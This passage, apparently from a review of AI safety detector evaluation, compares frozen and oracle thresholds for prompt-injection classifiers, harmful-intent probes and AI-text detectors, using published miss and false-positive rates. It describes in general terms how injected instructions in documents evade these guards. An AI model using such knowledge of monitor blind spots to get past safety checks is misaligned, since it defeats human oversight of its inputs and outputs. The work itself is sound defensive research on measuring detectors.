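Some of the same Anthropic researchers worked on a later study of this weakness. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on open models to look for suspicious content in several passages, so that a few technical terms alone would not trigger an alarm. They report a 36% improvement over strong earlier probes in the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. That 1% is measured on each test set's own harmless examples, which makes the threshold a budget oracle. Ordinary chats and biology conversations can therefore have different thresholds, whereas a deployed probe would need either one threshold for both or a way to identify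 the kind of conversation in advance.

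## Direct comparisons of frozen and oracle thresholds in detectors that read text

The detectors in this section read text rather than a language model's activations. They are relevant because their evaluators published results at both frozen and oracle thresholds on the same test data, which hardly anyone has done for activation-based detectors across different prompt sources. Most of the evidence comes from three 2026 studies, two on prompt injection and one on distinguishing AI-written text from human writing.

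A threshold works the same way on any score, so the calibration rules, the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and the two kinds of oracle all carry over to probes. The size of the gaps may not carry over, because it depends on how far the scores shift between prompt sources, and a text classifier's scores may shift quite differently from a probe's. These text classifiers also don't require choosing a layer, as probes do.

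### Thresholds moved from short prompts to documents

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each detector's threshold came from 399 harmless direct prompts, at a 1% false-positive budget, and stayed fixed on four other sources. (The paper counts five shifts, but one is the direct set itself, where the 1% rate holds by construction.)

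Two of the sources are emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In the harmful version, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the hijack version, it changes the form of the reply, such as by having the model translate or encode it. The other two sources are a set of jailbreaks with ordinary prompts for comparison and NotInject, which contains harmless prompts with words typical of injections. The table gives the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate.

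| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% |
| Documents, harmful | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% |
| Documents, hijack | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% |
| NotInject | no attacks, 46.0% | no attacks, 19.2% | no attacks, 13.0% |

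Biswas then set the threshold on each source's harmless prompts in turn, always at a 1% false-positive rate. When the source is also the target, the threshold is a budget oracle. The next table gives the miss rates for the six combinations of detector and new target that the paper lists.

| Detector and target | Set on direct prompts | Set on jailbreak set | Set on NotInject | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
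| ProtectAI-v2, harmful | 65.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2, hijack | 69.3% | 74.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2, jailbreaks | 13.6% | 14.1% | 94.7% | 14.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, harmful | 21.7% | 85.0% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, hijack | 69.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, hijack | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the oracle misses more attacks than the frozen threshold from direct prompts, because a budget oracle has to keep false alarms at 1% and the frozen threshold exceeded that limit on all of these targets. For ProtectAI-v2, meeting the budget on documents raises the threshold from 0.028 to 1.000 after rounding, and the detector then catches one of the 60 harmful injections and one of the 150 hijacks.

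The frozen threshold is no better for ProtectAI-v2, despite its lower miss rate. It catches 35% of the harmful injections and 31% of the hijacks while flagging 40% of the harmless documents. Flagging documents at random at the same rate would have caught more attacks. The AUROCs are 0.444 and 0.424, which means harmless documents tend to score higher than those with an injection. Any threshold is therefore unlikely to work well, so recalibration can't repair this detector on documents.

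Biswas extends this conclusion to all three detectors on indirect attacks, which goes too far for Prompt Guard 2 86M on harmful injections, where its AUROC is 0.894. The oracle threshold misses 68% of these injections at a 1% false-positive budget, but the frozen threshold catches 78% at a false-positive rate of 14.5%. The oracle shows only what is achievable within its budget, and an operator who sends flagged documents to a second check might accept the higher rate.

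In the same row, the miss rate is 22%, 85% or 100% depending on which harmless prompts set the threshold. All three thresholds are frozen with a 1% budget, so knowing that a threshold is frozen is not enough to predict the miss rate. In the jailbreak row for ProtectAI-v2, by contrast, the direct threshold and the oracle differ by only two attacks out of 396.

#### A missing oracle

Biswas also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" over "No" when asked whether a text contains an injection. Its AUROC on hijacks is 0.909, but at the threshold set on direct prompts it misses 80.5% of hijacks and flags about one harmless document in 777. Biswas calls this purely a threshold problem, because the scores still rank attacks above harmless documents.

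The judge's threshold is certainly too strict for a 1% false-positive budget, but the paper gives no oracle result for the judge, which would have shown how much a better threshold would help. If the scores for attacks and benign inputs followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.909 would mean missing about 67% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The real scores may not follow such distributions, but much of the failure could remain after recalibration.

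The results are also limited because all the indirect attacks use documents from one source and put the instruction at the end. The texts are short, with a median of 19 tokens, so the false-positive rates may not apply to the long documents that real applications process.

### Where freezing costs almost nothing

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) measured oracle gaps for several versions of a detector of AI-written text. For each version, they chose the threshold that maximised balanced accuracy on validation data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human-written texts that the detector does not flag. They then compared the balanced accuracy at that threshold on each benchmark with the best any threshold could reach there, so their oracle is an accuracy oracle.

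Of the 24 gaps, 18 were below one percentage point. The other six came from HC3-SI, a set of summaries, translations and paraphrases in which the AI text keeps the meaning of the human original.

| Benchmark | Average gap | Gap for the released version |
|---|---|---|
| HC3-QA | 0.11 points | 0.01 points |
| M4 | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| MAGE | 0.35 points | 0.10 points |
| HC3-SI | 4.15 points | 2.97 points |

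The largest gap on HC3-SI was 13.58 points. These test sets are large (HC3-SI has 38,110 texts), so fitting the oracle threshold to noise in the test set can't explain gaps of several points, though it could explain much of the smallest gaps.

For the released version, balanced accuracy on HC3-SI is 83.5% at the frozen threshold and would be about 86.5% at the oracle threshold. The oracle figure is still almost ten points below the version's frozen result on MAGE, so most of the difficulty comes from the detector's scores rather than the threshold.

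The detector was trained on other texts from the same sources as HC3-QA, M4 and MAGE, so the small gaps on these benchmarks are what the theory predicts when there is little shift. They don't show that frozen thresholds perform nearly as well as oracle thresholds in general. The HC3 training data contained only question answering, so HC3-SI is closer to a transfer test.

The paper contains another such test, for which it reports no oracle, but we can work out a minimum gap from the AUROC. Let J be the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate at any threshold. The ROC curve then never rises more than J above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Rearranging gives

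best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2).

On 669,008 academic texts from a separate collection, an earlier version of the detector ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. By this formula, some threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of about 97.8%. The frozen threshold reached 94.7% and wrongly flagged 10.6% of the human-written texts. The oracle gap is therefore at least about three points.

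Balanced accuracy can also hide differences that matter to an operator. Suppose a frozen threshold has a false-positive rate of 4% and misses 1% of attacks, while the oracle threshold has a false-positive rate of 1% and misses 3%. Their balanced accuracies differ by only half a point, but the frozen threshold raises four times as many false alarms.

Mady and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the accuracy curve. If the curve had a flat top, a frozen threshold could fall almost anywhere along it with little loss of accuracy. HC3-QA and M4 have flat tops, and HC3-SI has a sharp peak. But within benchmarks, a wider flat top did not consistently go with a smaller gap, and they conclude that the benchmark itself matters more.

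The paper's main benchmark, RAID, uses budget oracles. Its organisers set a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of text, such as news and poetry, so that the detector flags exactly 5% of the human-written texts of that kind. An operator would have to know the kind of text in advance to do the same. Three training runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.7 points in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, so a single run is weak evidence for small differences between detectors.

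### A design that bars test labels from the threshold

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, kept test labels out of every decision that a deployed system would depend on. They compared both Prompt Guard 2 models with Jev, a commercial model trained to return reliable probabilities, and with GPT-5.5 as a judge. They wrote the judge's prompts on one set of examples, adjusted the detectors' probabilities on a second set of 2,000, and calibrated the judge on a third set of 1,000. Then they fixed everything and tested on 47,611 other examples.

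The table compares the detectors' results at the default threshold of 0.5 with their detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate on the test set. That detection rate comes from a budget oracle, although Lan and colleagues use it only to describe the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 0.5 | Misses at 0.5 | Misses at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 4.8% | 64.9% | 87.5% |
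| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 10.0% | 93.2% | 98.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 14.3% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 13.0% | 17.1% | 91.6% |

Detectors again miss more attacks at the budget oracle threshold than at the fixed threshold of 0.5, because 0.5 allowed far more than 1% false alarms. The difference is most striking for the judge, which misses 17% of attacks at 0.5 and 92% at the budget oracle threshold.

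The default threshold of Prompt Guard 2 86M is a bad choice for this data. It flags 10.0% of the harmless examples and only 6.8% of the attacks, for a balanced accuracy of 48%. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.757 guarantees that some threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of at least 65%, so an accuracy oracle would gain about 17 points or more.

Some of that gain might have little to do with recognising attacks. About 86% of the attacks come from the benchmark BIPIA, and 97% of the harmless examples come from PIDS-Bench. Fitting a threshold to the pooled test set can therefore improve results by using any difference between the two benchmarks, including length or format. In an operator's traffic, attacks and harmless text would not be split by source in this way.

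The study uses an oracle mainly to evaluate a two-stage system, in which a detector decides the clear cases alone and sends the uncertain ones to the judge. Lan and colleagues used the test results to work out how many inputs each detector would have to send for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks. Every detector had to send more than 91.8% of its inputs, and the system then blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs.

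They state that this figure describes the test and isn't a threshold anyone should deploy. The negative conclusion is safe because the test labels could only make the system look better. If reaching the target takes over 90% of inputs even with the labels, an operator without them is unlikely to need substantially fewer on similar data. But the conclusion depends on the judge's threshold, which flagged 98.6% of harmless prompts in its calibration set, so a better judge might change the result.

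### What oracle thresholds are good for

The best argument for reporting an oracle result is that it bounds what any threshold could achieve with a given score. ProtectAI-v2 misses 98% of attacks at a 1% budget even with an oracle threshold, so a bad choice of threshold for that budget can't explain the misses. A frozen result alone can't rule out that explanation.

If a detector does poorly even at the oracle threshold, it is poor on that benchmark, but a good result may be partly noise, because an accuracy oracle also fits noise in the test set. There may also be no way to find that threshold in advance.

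How much of an oracle's advantage is noise depends on how many choices it makes using the labels. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside detection. Its oracle picks the best of several models separately for each of 240 geometry problems, using 16 answers per model. The observed gap was 0.113, but in simulations sampling noise alone produced a gap of 0.096 on average. An oracle that picks a single threshold for thousands of prompts has far less room to fit noise, but one that picks a threshold for each small attack family is closer to this case.

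#### Telling a bad score from a bad threshold

A detector can do poorly at a frozen threshold because the model is weak or because the threshold is badly placed, and an oracle threshold helps to tell which. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim trained the same text classifier with five random seeds and set each threshold on validation data, getting 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. They warn that differences between groups of detectors may reflect where the thresholds lie instead of what the models can do.

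Held-out recalibration can support the same diagnosis without the optimistic bias, as Schwarz's refits on matched pairs did. A threshold fitted on only some of the prompts is usually a little worse than the best one, so the held-out result understates how well the detector could perform with the same score. Reporting both the oracle and held-out results therefore gives a range that contains the true optimum on average, and the diagnosis is clear when that range is narrow.

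Evaluators can also publish the error rates at every threshold and mark the frozen one. Shire and Kim report results across the whole range of thresholds, and Mady and colleagues plot accuracy curves with the frozen threshold marked. Readers can then see how much a different threshold would have changed the results, and the evaluator doesn't have to present the best result as the detector's performance.

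#### Comparing detectors at equal false-positive rates

Oracle thresholds also let researchers compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, compare their company's detector with competitors' detectors this way. For each benchmark where a competitor has published its false-positive rate, they reset their detector's threshold on the test data to match that rate.

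They acknowledge that this is double-dipping and slightly overstates their detector's results, since the competitor's published figure isn't adjusted this way. To compensate, they resample the test data many times, choose a new threshold in some of the resamples, and claim no win if the competitor's result falls inside the resulting interval. This accounts for some of the uncertainty but doesn't remove the bias. Giving every detector the same oracle, as Mishra and colleagues did, is fairer.

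Goehausen and Sousa present a single threshold for all 16 benchmarks as their main result. They say in one part of the paper that they chose it on inner validation data, but in another they describe a search over the pooled held-out predictions, which are also the predictions they score. If the second account is right, the main result also uses an oracle threshold. With one threshold for 12,111 examples, the effect of fitting noise would be small.

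#### Operators do recalibrate

The strongest objection to judging a detector only by its result at a frozen threshold is that few operators would keep a threshold that produced far too many false alarms. They would collect data and reset it. The result at an oracle threshold might then be a better guide to long-term performance than the result at a threshold set on unrelated prompts.

This argument is sound for false-positive budgets, and it is also why a budget oracle is seldom necessary. An operator can often reset such a threshold without labels. If attacks make up a share π of traffic, a threshold that flags 1% of all prompts has a false-positive rate of at most 1%/(1 − π), which is barely above 1% when attacks are rare. An evaluator can imitate this by setting the threshold on one part of the harmless prompts and testing on the rest. Biswas had 778 harmless documents, so each half would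 hold 389, more than the 299 needed to certify a 1% budget. The false-positive rate may drift if later prompts come from a different source. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over better between two collections of real-user prompts than from curated instructions, though still not exactly.

An accuracy oracle is harder to justify this way, because copying it requires labelled attacks of the kind the detector will face. A few labels sometimes help. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks of language-model failures, such as answering a jailbreak or flattering the user, and recommends setting its threshold on ten labelled examples from the task at hand. This raised F1 where Jev flagged too few cases at a threshold of 0.5, but lowered it by 0.025 on benchmarks with well-validated labels. Ten examples are also too few to establish that the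 false-positive rate is low.

Refitting a threshold can even increase the average loss when one kind of error is rare and serious. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines classifiers that act automatically when their confidence is high enough and otherwise ask for a human review. For one classifier, with a wrong action counted as 100 reviews, a threshold fitted on half of the data gave an average loss of 0.90 reviews per item on new data. A threshold of 0.99, calculated from that ratio without any fitting, gave 0.59. The paper treats this difference as suggestive because it came from five wrong actions with the fitted threshold and one with the other, among 1,000 items. A threshold meant to catch nearly all of a rare kind of attack would also have to be fitted on few examples.

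Held-out recalibration therefore works when target data is plentiful, the evaluator keeps related prompts on the same side of the split, and future prompts resemble those collected. Small benchmarks are the main exception. Half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts are enough to certify a 5% budget but not a 1% one, and splitting a family of only 60 attacks gives two very imprecise miss rates. An oracle threshold on the full set may then be the most informative diagnostic available, provided the evaluator labels it as an oracle and reports the frozen result beside it.
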